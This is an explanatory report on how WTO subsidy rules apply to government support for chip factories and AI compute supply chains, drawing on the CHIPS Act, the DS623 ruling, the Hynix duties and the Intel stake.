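# Subsidy and industrial policy rules for semiconductor and compute supply chains

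## Why do governments subsidise chips and computing power, and what is a subsidy in trade law?

Semiconductor subsidies are payments, tax breaks and other support that governments give to companies that make chips, the silicon circuits inside phones, cars, missiles and AI systems. In the United States and Europe, most of the money goes to fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Governments also compete for data centres full of AI chips, which provide the computing power, or compute, to train and run AI systems. Trade law covers subsidies because one country's subsidy can take sales or factories away from another. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose member governments negotiate trade rules and settle disputes under them, has had detailed rules on subsidies to goods since 1995, in its Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Agreement).

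### From design to data centre

An AI chip usually starts with an American designer. Nvidia leads the field, ahead of AMD and Broadcom, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) traces how such companies pass their designs to fabs that mostly Asian firms run. The fab prints the circuit onto a wafer with light. For the finest circuits, sold as "5 nanometre" and below, it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. (The nanometre figure once tracked real dimensions. Below about 14 nanometres, as OECD's *The chip landscape* notes, it has partly become a marketing label.)

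Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory that supply the processor with data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates the processors for the leading AI chips, then places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two.

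The scarcest input for AI chips has changed from year to year. In late 2024 and early 2025, four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. After TSMC expanded that capacity, memory ran short, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Over 2024 and 2025, the four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers, because phones and PCs need those too. A new processor fab alone would therefore have done little to increase the supply of AI chips in 2025, though Epoch AI expects processor wafers to become a tighter limit in the next few years.

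Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at most of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index squares each supplier's market share, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Concentration rises with distance from the customer, from 1,410 for cloud computing to 2,030 for chip design software, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced packaging and 10,000 for EUV lithography.

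Five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) held 87% of the world's working fab capacity in September 2025, according to the OECD, but the leader varies by type of chip. Taiwan leads in advanced processors, with capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. South Korea leads in standard memory. China leads in processors made with older methods, which are among the chips officials call foundational or legacy. The OECD counts a fab's whole capacity under every type of chip it can make, so these figures are rough.

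Akimitsu gives Taiwan a much larger share, 92% of leading-edge processors. That figure is not current, as it comes from a 2021 source that predates TSMC's plants in Arizona. The OECD's category is also broader, covering everything below 20 nanometres. Taiwan leads in the most advanced chips on either measure.

Most finished AI chips end up in American data centres. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports a later Epoch AI estimate that gives the United States 78% of the compute that came onto the market in the first half of 2026. The estimate uses customs records, which works because firms package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China gets about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by performance, because export controls leave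 it with less powerful chips.

A country can also host a plant without controlling it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss-based companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but places only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam shows the reverse, with one position linked to its firms and four on its territory. Fab subsidies mostly pay for positions on a country's territory, and the plant's owner may well be foreign.

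### What governments pay

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants, loans and loan guarantees to chip plants, $11 billion for research under the Commerce Department and $2 billion for a defence microelectronics network. It also created a tax credit, initially worth 25% of a company's investment in a chip plant. *A World of Chips Acts*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an early estimate of $46 billion for the credit's cost. The credit has no fixed ceiling, because its cost rises with the amount companies invest. US states also subsidise plants. New York, for example, is giving Micron $5.5 billion for two memory-chip plants near Syracuse.

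The European Chips Act of 2023 has a headline figure of €43 billion up to 2030, but only €3.3 billion of that comes from the EU budget. Member states are to provide most of the rest, and some of it is private money. According to an analysis for the Austrian government quoted by CSIS, it was hard to tell who was funding what. Each payment by a member state is also state aid, the EU's term for public support that favours particular firms, and needs the European Commission's approval, whereas the US federal government has no such power over subsidies from states such as New York.

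Both sets of figures date from 2024 and describe what legislators planned, not what companies have received. The world total is higher than the American and European sums, because Japan has funded a new chipmaker, Rapidus, and China, South Korea, Taiwan and India also run programmes. Adding up the headline figures for all seven would be misleading, since a loan that the borrower repays costs the state far less than a grant of the same size.

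Data centres, by contrast, are built overwhelmingly with company money. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters that year, or about 2% of US GDP. Governments that want a share of this spending tend to offer what the companies lack. The Gulf states, for example, advertise energy and capital.

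### Why they pay

Economists traditionally justify subsidies as a remedy for market failure. A fab trains workers whom other firms later hire, attracts specialised suppliers to the area and spreads know-how to nearby firms. Its owner cannot charge for these benefits, so private investors build less than would be worthwhile for the country. Bown (2024), in *Modern Industrial Policy and the World Trade Organization*, sets out two tests for such a subsidy. The Mill test requires that the industry eventually survive without help. The Bastable test is stricter, requiring that the later benefits, discounted to the present, exceed the cost. Bown finds that some past programmes probably passed the first test, and that few studies have checked the second. He adds that newer programmes often try to bring back industries a country once had, whereas the older theory was about countries developing an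 industry for the first time.

Governments also subsidise chips to secure supply, an argument that the pandemic made popular. US carmakers reportedly lost production of some four million vehicles to chip shortages in and after 2020. A senior German official put his country's loss in 2021 at 1 to 1.5% of GDP. Other plants could not easily fill the gap because, as the OECD found, a fab that specialises in analog or power chips cannot make advanced processors or memory. US exposure is uneven across the supply chain. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share at 47% of the world's chipmaking equipment but 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging.

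Arithmetic in Akimitsu's paper helps distinguish the risk of a price rise from the risk of a supply cutoff. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium, a metal that some chips need and of which China produces about 99%, is a tiny share of a chip's cost, so its price could multiply with little effect on buyers downstream. But without gallium, those chips can't be made. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. High-bandwidth memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025, so both a price rise and a cutoff would hurt.

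A plant that exists as insurance may never pass the Mill test, which requires a supported industry to eventually survive without support, and arguably it does not need to. If the benefit lasts only while the plant operates, the subsidy may have to continue for as long.

Armed forces want chips from suppliers they trust, sometimes in quantities too small to be worthwhile for a commercial fab. The first CHIPS Act award, in December 2023, was $35 million for BAE Systems to quadruple its output of specialised devices for F-15 and F-35 fighter jets, satellites and other defence systems. Most military demand is harder to separate from civilian demand. In January 2024 the Commerce Department announced $162 million for Microchip Technology, whose products go into cars, mobile phones, aircraft and weapons. Chipmaking is therefore a dual-use industry, one whose products, plants or research serve both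 civil and military customers. The same wafer can go to either kind of customer, and about three-quarters of the fabs that make older-generation processors also make other types of chip, according to the OECD. Defence ministries also want the advanced processors that train commercial AI models. A government can therefore claim, with some truth, that almost any fab is a military asset.

Governments also subsidise chips out of rivalry. Both Chips Acts, in CSIS's account, were responses to a rising China as well as to dependence on Taiwan, and the American one probably encouraged the European one. Bown lists technological supremacy among the aims that set current programmes apart from earlier ones. Rivalry is the motive most likely to defeat itself, because a country gains less ground when others are building too. In May 2024 the US industry's trade association and the Boston Consulting Group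 forecast that, with the US Act's help, American chip capacity would grow by 203% by 2032, but that the US share of world capacity would rise only from 10% to 14%. Both figures can be right only if world capacity more than doubles over the same period.

Economists describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government gains by subsidising, whatever the others do, but all of them may end up worse off than if they had all held back. In the view that Bown presents as dominant in economics, the WTO exists to get governments out of such situations by making them take account of the costs they impose on each other. It does not forbid industrial policy as such.

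### The three-part definition

The SCM Agreement's definition of a subsidy has three parts: a financial contribution by a government or public body, a benefit to the recipient, and specificity. The government's reason for paying is not part of the definition, which Trade Compliance Center's *WTO* gives in full.

Financial contribution is a broad term. It covers every common form of chip support, including support in which no money leaves the treasury.

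| Form of support | Example | Wording in Article 1 it falls under |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $6.6 billion to TSMC for its Arizona fabs | Direct transfer of funds |
| Loan | Up to $5 billion to TSMC | Direct transfer of funds |
| Equity stake | The state buys shares in a chipmaker | Direct transfer of funds |
| Loan guarantee | Part of the $39 billion in the CHIPS Act | Potential transfer of funds |
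| Tax credit | 25% of investment in a US chip plant | Revenue forgone |
| Land or power | A site or electricity below the market price | Goods or services other than general infrastructure |

The definition of a subsidy also covers payments that a government directs a private body to make. It excludes general infrastructure, such as a public road that anyone may use. A substation that serves one data centre is harder to classify.

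A benefit means, roughly, that the recipient did better than it would have on the market. Suppose a state bank lends a chipmaker $1 billion at 3% when commercial lenders would have charged 7%. The benefit is the four-point difference, or $40 million a year, rather than the full $1 billion. At 7% there would be no benefit, and so no subsidy, even though the state is the lender. This comparison is easy when similar commercial loans exist, but much harder when the state buys a stake in a company that no private investor would fund.

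The specificity test in Article 2 separates support for particular firms or industries from policies for the whole economy. Support is specific if the law limits it to certain enterprises, as with a programme open only to chip plants. Support that goes automatically to any firm meeting neutral criteria, such as a given number of employees, is not specific. A scheme that is open to all on paper may still be specific if only a few firms use it, or if a few receive a disproportionate share. Support for selected firms in a designated region is also specific, but a generally applicable tax rate is not.

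Of the subsidies that meet all three parts, the agreement prohibits only two kinds outright, those conditional on exporting and those conditional on using domestic instead of imported goods. It automatically treats both kinds as specific, and a government that complains about them does not have to show harm. Other specific subsidies are actionable, which means that a government may grant them unless another member proves defined kinds of harm, such as lost sales or undercut prices.

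### Appeals that nobody hears

A recent case shows how the definition works and how little effect a ruling may have. In 2024, China complained about US clean-energy tax credits that paid a bonus for domestic content. A WTO panel found on 30 January 2026 that the credits were prohibited subsidies. The US trade office, USTR (2026), responded that the panel had ignored the harm from Chinese excess capacity and that WTO rules were inadequate to deal with it. The United States appealed on 24 February (South Centre, *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, 2026).

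Nobody could hear the appeal because the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal court, needs three members for each case, and the United States had blocked new appointments until too few remained. The EU says in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) that guaranteed binding dispute settlement was lost on 11 December 2019. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

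A government that loses a subsidy case can block the panel's ruling by appealing it, because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal. Under Articles 4.8 and 7.6 of the SCM Agreement, members adopt a panel's report within 30 days unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. The loser's time to comply starts only after adoption, and the winner can get permission to retaliate only after that time has run out.

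Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who heads the WTO, accepts that such a ruling "goes into the void" but says the system still works. Members have continued to bring cases despite the paralysis, 55 so far according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Since 2020, some members, including China, Brazil and the EU, have also agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration, so a Chinese complaint about a European fab subsidy could still end in a binding ruling. The United States has not joined, so a complaint about an American subsidy probably could not end in one unless the US government chose to accept the result.

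A country can act against subsidised imports without a WTO ruling. If its own investigation finds that the imports injure domestic producers, it can impose a countervailing duty, an extra import duty that offsets the subsidy. The duty applies only to goods entering the country that imposes it, according to the US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. It therefore doesn't help a chipmaker that loses customers in a third country to a subsidised rival, a loss the WTO procedure was meant to address.

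## How do WTO rules test a subsidy to a chip factory?

Suppose a government gives a company $3 billion towards a fab that will sell $5 billion of chips a year. The grant meets the three-part definition of a subsidy because it is a transfer of public money, no private investor would have made such a gift, and only a chipmaker could get it. Whether the grant breaks WTO rules depends on the conditions attached to it and, if those are acceptable, on the harm it does to other members.

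### Conditions that make a subsidy illegal

Article 3 of the SCM Agreement bans subsidies conditional on exporting or on using domestic goods, even if the company must also meet other conditions. The condition can also be implicit if it follows necessarily from the wording of the measure, as Lee explains in *Revival of Industrial Policy*, based on earlier WTO rulings.

A government may, however, require the company to build on its territory. In 2017 the Appellate Body overturned a panel's finding that a Washington State tax break, tied to Boeing's building the 777X airliner there, was a prohibited subsidy. It reasoned that a requirement to produce in a certain place is not a requirement to use domestic goods. So a government can make our $3 billion conditional on building the fab in Arizona or Dresden, but not on buying the machines from an American or German supplier.

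Lee finds a possible breach of this kind in China. In December 2022 Reuters reported that China was preparing a $143 billion package for its chip industry, including a 20% subsidy on the cost of chipmaking equipment, apparently only for equipment from Chinese firms. A subsidy on those terms would be prohibited, but Lee's only evidence was a press report of a plan.

A fab in a small country may sell nearly all its chips abroad, but under a footnote to Article 3, a subsidy is not an export subsidy merely because the recipient exports. The grant must be tied to actual or expected exports. In its 2011 ruling on Airbus, the Appellate Body suggested comparing the expected split between home and foreign sales with and without the subsidy. If the fab would export 80% of its chips either way, there is no sign of a tie, but if the terms of the grant raise the expected share from 50% to 80%, the complainant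 has some evidence of one.

The first WTO complaint that any government brought against China was about favouring domestic chips, although it ended without a ruling. China charged 17% value-added tax on chips but refunded domestic producers whatever they paid above 3%. On a $100 chip, the tax therefore came to $17 if the chip was imported and about $3 if it was made in China. The United States complained in March 2004 (the case is DS309 in the WTO's numbering). By July the two had settled, and China ended the refunds by April 2005. The American complaint rested mainly on the GATT rule against taxing imports more heavily than domestic goods, so nobody had to decide whether the refund was a prohibited subsidy. (Lee dates China's concession to 2007, but that is the year of a separate settlement over other Chinese tax refunds.)

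### The ruling on American clean-energy credits

The January 2026 ruling against the United States (DS623) is the best recent guide to how a panel applies Article 3. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave clean-energy projects a basic tax credit, plus a bonus if they used enough American material. To get the bonus, a project had to use American steel and iron wherever the rule covered them, and a share of its manufactured components had to be American too, starting at 40% and rising to 55% for most projects (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*).

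The United States did not dispute that the bonus broke the rules. Its only defence was the exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals" in Article XX(a) of the GATT. It argued that China's non-market practices offended American norms of fair competition.

The panel checked the American account of the law's purpose against the text, the legislative history and the way the credit worked. The Commerce and Treasury secretaries of the time, Gina Raimondo and Janet Yellen, had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing, not morals. The credit's design didn't fit a moral purpose either. A project built with foreign steel still got the basic credit, and it lost the bonus whether the steel came from China or from Japan, Canada or the EU. The components rule also allowed some Chinese parts.

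China also cited the CHIPS Act and other American programmes as evidence that the United States itself pursued policies that could be called non-market. The panel accepted that this evidence cast doubt on whether Americans held a broad moral conviction against such policies. A government that subsidises its own chip industry will therefore find it hard to defend a local-content rule as a moral objection to other countries' subsidies.

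The panel never ruled on a second American defence. The credit for electric cars excluded "foreign entities of concern" from the supply chain, and USTR (2025) justified that exclusion on national security grounds. Congress then ended the credit, and China withdrew this part of its complaint in October 2025.

Even a sincere moral purpose might not have justified the subsidy, because Article XX is part of the GATT and the ban on local-content subsidies is in the SCM Agreement. Lee reports that, in the mainstream view, Article XX is no defence to a breach of the SCM Agreement. Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, who thinks the exceptions for natural resources and for plant and animal life would have been more plausible choices than public morals. Tucker attributes the choice to the Trump administration's dislike of the Biden climate policies it was defending. Naidu adds that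 the quality of the defence matters less when a government can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

The panel set 1 October 2026 as a reasonable date for withdrawing the bonus credits, according to The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The date passed without legal effect because the United States had appealed in February. Article 4 allows a panel 90 days to report on a prohibited subsidy, but this one reported 16 months after WTO members established it. Naidu notes that the EU has put similar origin conditions into its Industrial Accelerator Act, which has already drawn formal challenges at the WTO.

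### Proving harm

Most chip subsidies are not conditional on exports or on the use of domestic inputs, so a complainant has to prove that they cause "adverse effects". Article 5 recognises three kinds. The first is injury to the complainant's domestic industry. The second is the loss of a benefit that the complainant had negotiated. Lee gives the example of a country that cuts its tariff on a product by 15% and then gives its own producers a subsidy worth 15% of their costs. The third, "serious prejudice", is the most important for chips because it includes harm in markets outside the complainant's borders.

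Article 6 lists the forms serious prejudice can take. Subsidised American chips might displace Korean chips in the United States, or in a third country such as India. They might undercut the price of Korean chips in the same market, hold that price down or win sales a Korean company would otherwise have made. For displacement in a third country, the complainant normally needs at least a year of market data. A rise in the subsidising country's share of the world market also counts, but only for primary products and commodities, which probably excludes chips.

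Until the end of 1999, Article 6.1 presumed serious prejudice if a subsidy exceeded 5% of the product's value, covered an industry's operating losses or forgave debts to the state. The subsidising government then had to prove that no harm had followed. The presumption lapsed because Article 31, which Trade Compliance Center reproduces with the rest of the agreement, limited it to five years unless members extended it, and they did not. Lee argues that the awards to Intel, TSMC and Samsung may well exceed the 5% threshold. That calculation may help to show that the awards are large, but a complainant would still have to prove the harm.

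Showing that a chip subsidy caused lost sales could be difficult. Lee argues that Samsung and TSMC would probably not have invested $37 billion and $65 billion in the United States without subsidies, because production costs there are up to 40% higher. This is good evidence that the subsidies changed where the fabs were built, but weaker evidence that anyone lost sales. If a subsidy only covers the extra cost of an American site, the fab has no price advantage over one in Taiwan. It may still add to world supply and push prices down, unless the company would have built the same capacity elsewhere.

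Who owns the fabs makes a complaint even less likely. Taiwan would have to argue that a TSMC plant in Arizona harms a Taiwanese industry that consists largely of TSMC. A complaint about older types of chip, where many unrelated companies compete on price, looks more promising than one about AI memory, which is scarce.

Export controls could defeat some claims. Under Article 6.7, displacement does not count as serious prejudice if the complainant was restricting its own exports of the product during the period, unless the restriction was isolated or insignificant. For example, the United States could hardly complain that subsidised Chinese AI chips had displaced Nvidia's in China while it was blocking sales of comparable Nvidia chips there. It could still try to prove lost sales or price effects, to which Article 6.7 does not apply, but a panel would surely ask how far the export controls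 had contributed to them.

If a complaint succeeds and the appeal problem doesn't block the ruling, the subsidising government can either withdraw the subsidy or keep it and remove the harm. If it does neither within six months, the complainant can ask to retaliate in proportion to the harm. If the subsidy is a prohibited one, the government has to withdraw it.

It is unclear what withdrawing a one-off grant requires once the company has spent it on buildings and equipment. In January 2000 a panel decided that an Australian maker of car leather had to repay a A$30 million grant in full. Several governments criticised the decision, and complainants have mostly avoided asking for repayment since. If withdrawal applies only to future payments, a government that pays the whole grant early risks less than one that pays in instalments.

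### A countervailing duty on chips

The size of a countervailing duty, the remedy that needs no WTO ruling, depends on how the investigators spread the subsidy over time and over sales. For our fab:

- $3 billion ÷ 10 years = $300 million a year
- $300 million ÷ $5 billion of yearly sales = 6%

The duty on a chip priced at $100 at the border could be up to $6. Under Article 19.4 the duty may not exceed the subsidy, and the agreement encourages a lower duty if that would be enough to remove the injury. An investigation has to stop if the subsidy is below 1% of the product's value, or 2% or less for most developing countries. The subsidy to our fab, at 6%, is well above both thresholds.

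The 6% subsidy rate ignores interest. A company that gets $3 billion today is better off than one that gets $300 million a year for ten years, and investigators usually add an amount to reflect this. Under the US Commerce Department's formula, with an interest rate of 6%, the subsidy rate starts at about 9.1% and falls to 6% in the tenth year. The number of years over which the grant is spread matters more. Chipmaking equipment ages fast, and if investigators spread the same grant over five years, the subsidy rate before interest is 12% a year, for half as long.

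The subsidy rate also depends on which sales figure investigators use. Spread over ten years, TSMC's $6.6 billion grant is about 0.7% of the roughly $90 billion the company sold worldwide in 2024, which is below the minimum. Investigators would more likely divide the annual amount by the far smaller sales of TSMC's American plants and get a much higher rate.

The process starts with an application from the importing country's chipmakers. Producers of at least 25% of domestic output have to support it, and they have to produce more than those who oppose it. The authorities then have 12 months, or 18 at most, to establish that the imports are subsidised and are causing injury. They may not blame the imports for harm from other causes, such as a fall in demand. A country with no chipmakers could argue that the imports are holding back the creation of an industry. Any duty on the imports ends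 after five years unless a review finds that the subsidy and the injury would probably continue or return.

According to the International Trade Administration, American chip producers are among the industries that have obtained such duties. But a duty on chips doesn't apply to most of them, because they usually cross the border inside phones, cars and computers. Suppose a $600 phone contains a $30 chip from our fab, and the subsidy on that chip is worth $1.80. Customs officers don't collect the duty, because the phone is a different product.

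The importing country could put a duty on the phone instead only if it had phone makers of its own that the imports were injuring. If the phone company had bought the chip from an unrelated supplier, the country would also have to show that the subsidy had lowered the price the phone company paid. Even then, the $1.80 subsidy is only 0.3% of the phone's $600 value, below the 1% minimum for a duty. With a subsidy of 6%, chips have to make up at least a sixth of a product's value for the subsidy to reach 1% of the whole. Few consumer goods come close to that share. An AI server might reach it, since chips account for much of its price. If they made up 60% of the server's value, the subsidy rate on the whole server would be 3.6%.

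### The Hynix rescue

The most thoroughly litigated chip subsidy was the bailout of Hynix, the South Korean memory maker now called SK Hynix. When memory prices collapsed in 2001, Hynix could not pay its debts. Its creditors extended loans, wrote off some debts and exchanged others for shares, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank refinanced its bonds. Hynix's competitors in the United States, Europe and Japan asked their governments for protection, and all three imposed duties. South Korea challenged each set of duties at the WTO.

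| Importer | Duty on Hynix | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.29% (2003) | DS296 | South Korea won before the panel in 2005, but the Appellate Body overturned the main findings and the duty stayed |
| European Union | 34.8% (2003) | DS299 | A panel in 2005 accepted part of the EU's case and faulted part of it; the EU cut the duty to 32.9% |
| Japan | 27.2% (2006) | DS336 | The Appellate Body ruled in 2007 that Japan was charging for benefits that had run out; Japan cut the duty to 9.1% |

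Some of the creditors were private banks, and the American case centered on them. A private loan is a subsidy only if the government "entrusts or directs" the bank to make it. South Korea argued that the banks were trying to save what they could of their own money. The panel examined each piece of American evidence separately and found that it did not prove government direction. The Appellate Body said the panel should have considered the evidence as a whole, since governments rarely put such instructions in writing. This part of the ruling matters for any country that steers credit to chipmakers through nominally commercial banks.

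Japan lost on timing because its investigators had spread the benefit of the October 2001 rescue over the five years from 2001 to 2005, but Japan imposed the duty in January 2006. By the investigators' own calculation, no benefit remained to offset. The same logic would apply to our $3 billion grant. If investigators spread it over five years, and the fab takes three years to build and another to reach full production, much of that period could be over before the imports do any harm.

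All three governments had dropped the duties by 2009, and Hynix survived. The duties must have reduced its sales, but it could supply American customers from its fab in Eugene, Oregon, whose chips were not imports. If the duties were meant to discourage governments from rescuing chipmakers, there is little sign that they worked, since South Korea's rescue succeeded despite duties in three large markets.

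### Are the American chip subsidies legal?

Lawyers disagree about whether the CHIPS Act complies with WTO rules. Kim, in *Chip Security*, argues that it breaches two basic rules of the GATT. Article I requires a member to treat products from all other members equally well, and Article III requires it to treat imported products no worse than domestic ones once they have entered the country. If Kim is right, a complainant would not need to prove adverse effects, and the United States would have to rely on an exception. Kim considers the exceptions for products in short supply, health, public morals and security, and expects all of them to fail.

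Lee reaches a milder conclusion under the SCM Agreement. The grants and the tax credit are specific subsidies, but they are actionable rather than prohibited because most of the money is not conditional on exporting or using domestic goods. Lee still thinks they are likely to harm other members.

For the grants, Lee's reading seems stronger. Article III:8(b) of the GATT expressly allows a government to pay subsidies exclusively to domestic producers. Without that clause, nearly every production subsidy would be illegal, and the category of actionable subsidies would serve little purpose. Kim's claim under Article I has a similar difficulty, because Article I governs how a country treats products from different places, and the grants went to American, Taiwanese and Korean companies for chips made in the United States.

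The tax credit is more open to challenge. In a 2018 case about Brazilian taxes, the Appellate Body held that the permission in Article III:8(b) covers money a government spends, not tax it chooses not to collect. A complainant could therefore try Kim's argument against the credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025. But it would still have to show that imported products get worse treatment, and the credit doesn't depend on where the company buys its equipment or sells its chips. A lithography machine from the Netherlands earns the same credit as an American one. This distinguishes the chip credit from the clean-energy bonus in DS623, which the panel found to breach Article III. If Congress added a domestic-content bonus for chip plants, Kim's argument would apply well to it.

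As of April 2025, Lee writes, no government had challenged any of the current chip subsidies before a WTO panel. China had only protested against the CHIPS Act at WTO meetings. Lee's explanation is that every large chip producer pays similar subsidies and would invite a case against its own by challenging another's. This is plausible, and it would also explain why China's formal complaint was about clean energy and electric cars. Another possible explanation is that harm is hard to prove while the fabs are still under construction.

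### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government converted support for Intel into an ownership stake, buying 433.3 million new shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money that Intel had been awarded but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. Intel had already received another $2.2 billion as ordinary grants.

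The purchase was a subsidy only if it conferred a benefit on Intel. Under Article 14(a), which governs duty calculations but also guides panels in other contexts, buying shares confers no benefit unless the purchase is inconsistent with the usual practice of private investors. The government paid $20.47 a share. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, and a few days earlier the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to pay $23 a share for a $2 billion stake. By that test, Intel received no subsidy from the purchase, because the government paid less per share than SoftBank had agreed to pay.

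The same $8.9 billion would all have been a subsidy if the government had paid it out as promised. The difference could matter for a countervailing duty. Intel sold about $53 billion of products in 2024. Grants of $11.1 billion spread over ten years would equal about 2.1% of those sales each year. With only $2.2 billion left as grants, the rate is about 0.4%, below the 1% minimum for a duty, though the tax credit and any help from US states would add to that.

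An investigator might reject this conclusion because SoftBank bought far fewer shares, and the price it paid does not prove that the market would have supplied another $8.9 billion on the same terms. Lenders may also charge Intel less now that the government has a stake in its survival, although the saving would be hard to estimate. The Hynix case was much easier to decide because the company was close to insolvency when its creditors took shares in place of debt. The US Commerce Department concluded that no reasonable private investor would have bought those shares, and it treated the whole amount as a grant. Intel was losing money in 2025, but private buyers were still willing to pay for its shares.

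### Research aid and the duty to report

From 1995 to 1999, countries could challenge some subsidies only in cases of serious damage. Article 8 gave this protection to aid for research, for poor regions and for adapting existing plants to new environmental laws. Under the research rule, a government could pay up to 75% of the cost of industrial research and up to 50% of the cost of "pre-competitive development", which could include a first prototype unfit for commercial use. For a project that covered both stages, the limit was the average of the two, so a $100 million project could receive up to $62.5 million.

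Article 8 lapsed with the 5% presumption, and research subsidies are now actionable like any others. If members revived Article 8, many chip programmes would be borderline cases. Lee describes the EU's Chips Joint Undertaking, which expects to manage nearly €11 billion by 2030, partly for pilot lines that help bring new technology "from the lab to the fab". Article 8 covered pilot projects only if nobody could convert them to industrial use. A well-equipped pilot line might fail that test because it is built to help move technology into production.

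A subsidy for a commercial fab never qualified as research aid. It might have qualified as regional aid if the fab stood in a region where income per head was no more than 85% of the national average or unemployment was at least 10% above the national average. But the aid had to be part of a general regional scheme in which no company received a disproportionate share, and a $3 billion grant to one chipmaker is unlikely to meet that condition. The African Group at the WTO wants members to reinstate protected categories of this kind. Naidu considers this the most precise proposal from developing countries and would use it to protect their industrial programmes.

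Governments need to know about a subsidy before they can challenge it. Article 25 requires each member to report its specific subsidies, including their form, amount, purpose and duration, with enough data for others to judge the effect on trade. Reporting a subsidy is not an admission that it breaks the rules. A member that suspects an unreported subsidy can ask about it and then raise it with the WTO's subsidies committee, but the agreement sets no penalty for failing to report.

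At the 30 October 2026 meeting of the WTO's subsidies committee, its chair, Raimondas Alisauskas of Lithuania, said he was seriously concerned about reporting. According to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026), only 73 members had submitted the full report due on 30 June 2025, and 93 had not. The share of members that report has fallen from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. Some governments lack the staff to report, but offering help does not seem to be enough. Only nine of the 33 members the WTO invited to a training round in November had said they would come.

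These figures overstate the problem for chips, since the committee was reviewing 2025 reports from China, the EU, Japan and South Korea. For those members, the issue is whether the reports are complete. A report can accurately list a national chip fund's yearly budget without showing which fab got the money, or whether the fund paid more for its shares than a private investor would have. Without those details, a rival government cannot do even the simple division that produced the 6% figure for our fab.

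## Does a national security purpose excuse a subsidy?

Lawyers disagree about whether the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, applies to the SCM Agreement, which contains the main rules on subsidies. The exception allows a member to depart from the GATT to protect its essential security interests. It seems a natural defence for a chip subsidy because chips go into nearly every modern weapon. Even if it applies to the SCM Agreement, a government would still have to fit its subsidy into one of the exception's clauses.

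### The clauses of Article XXI

| Clause | What it allows | Possible use for chips |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Withholding information if the government considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests | Keeping a fab's military customers secret |
| (b)(i) | Action on fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, and their raw materials | None |
| (b)(ii) | Action on trade in arms, and on trade in other goods meant to supply a military establishment | Export controls, support for defence chips |
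| (b)(iii) | Action in time of war or another emergency in international relations | Subsidies or controls during a crisis |
| (c) | Action to meet duties under the UN Charter to keep the peace | Export bans ordered by the Security Council |

Every clause under (b) requires that the member "considers" its action "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Much of the litigation has been about how far the word "considers" reaches. So far panels have interpreted only the emergency clause, (b)(iii).

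Clause (c) has come up in one dispute close to the chip industry, over Japan's 2019 tightening of controls on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) cites an argument that Japan could have relied on a 2004 Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But it is hard to see how a UN duty could require a government to subsidise a fab.

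### Does the exception reach the SCM Agreement?

The security exception in GATT Article XXI opens with "Nothing in this Agreement", which refers to the GATT. The SCM Agreement has no security exception of its own. Its only exceptions have lapsed, as *Are There 'Exceptions' to the SCM Agreement?* points out.

The wording of other WTO agreements suggests that the omission matters. The agreements on services and on intellectual property each contain a security exception, and the agreement on investment measures (TRIMs) applies all the GATT exceptions to its own rules in a single sentence. The negotiators evidently knew how to extend a security exception to other rules, and they didn't do so for subsidies. Under a general note to the WTO's goods agreements, a more specific agreement prevails if it conflicts with the GATT. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to let China use the GATT's general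 exceptions to excuse export duties it had promised to give up when it joined the WTO, because the promise did not refer to those exceptions.

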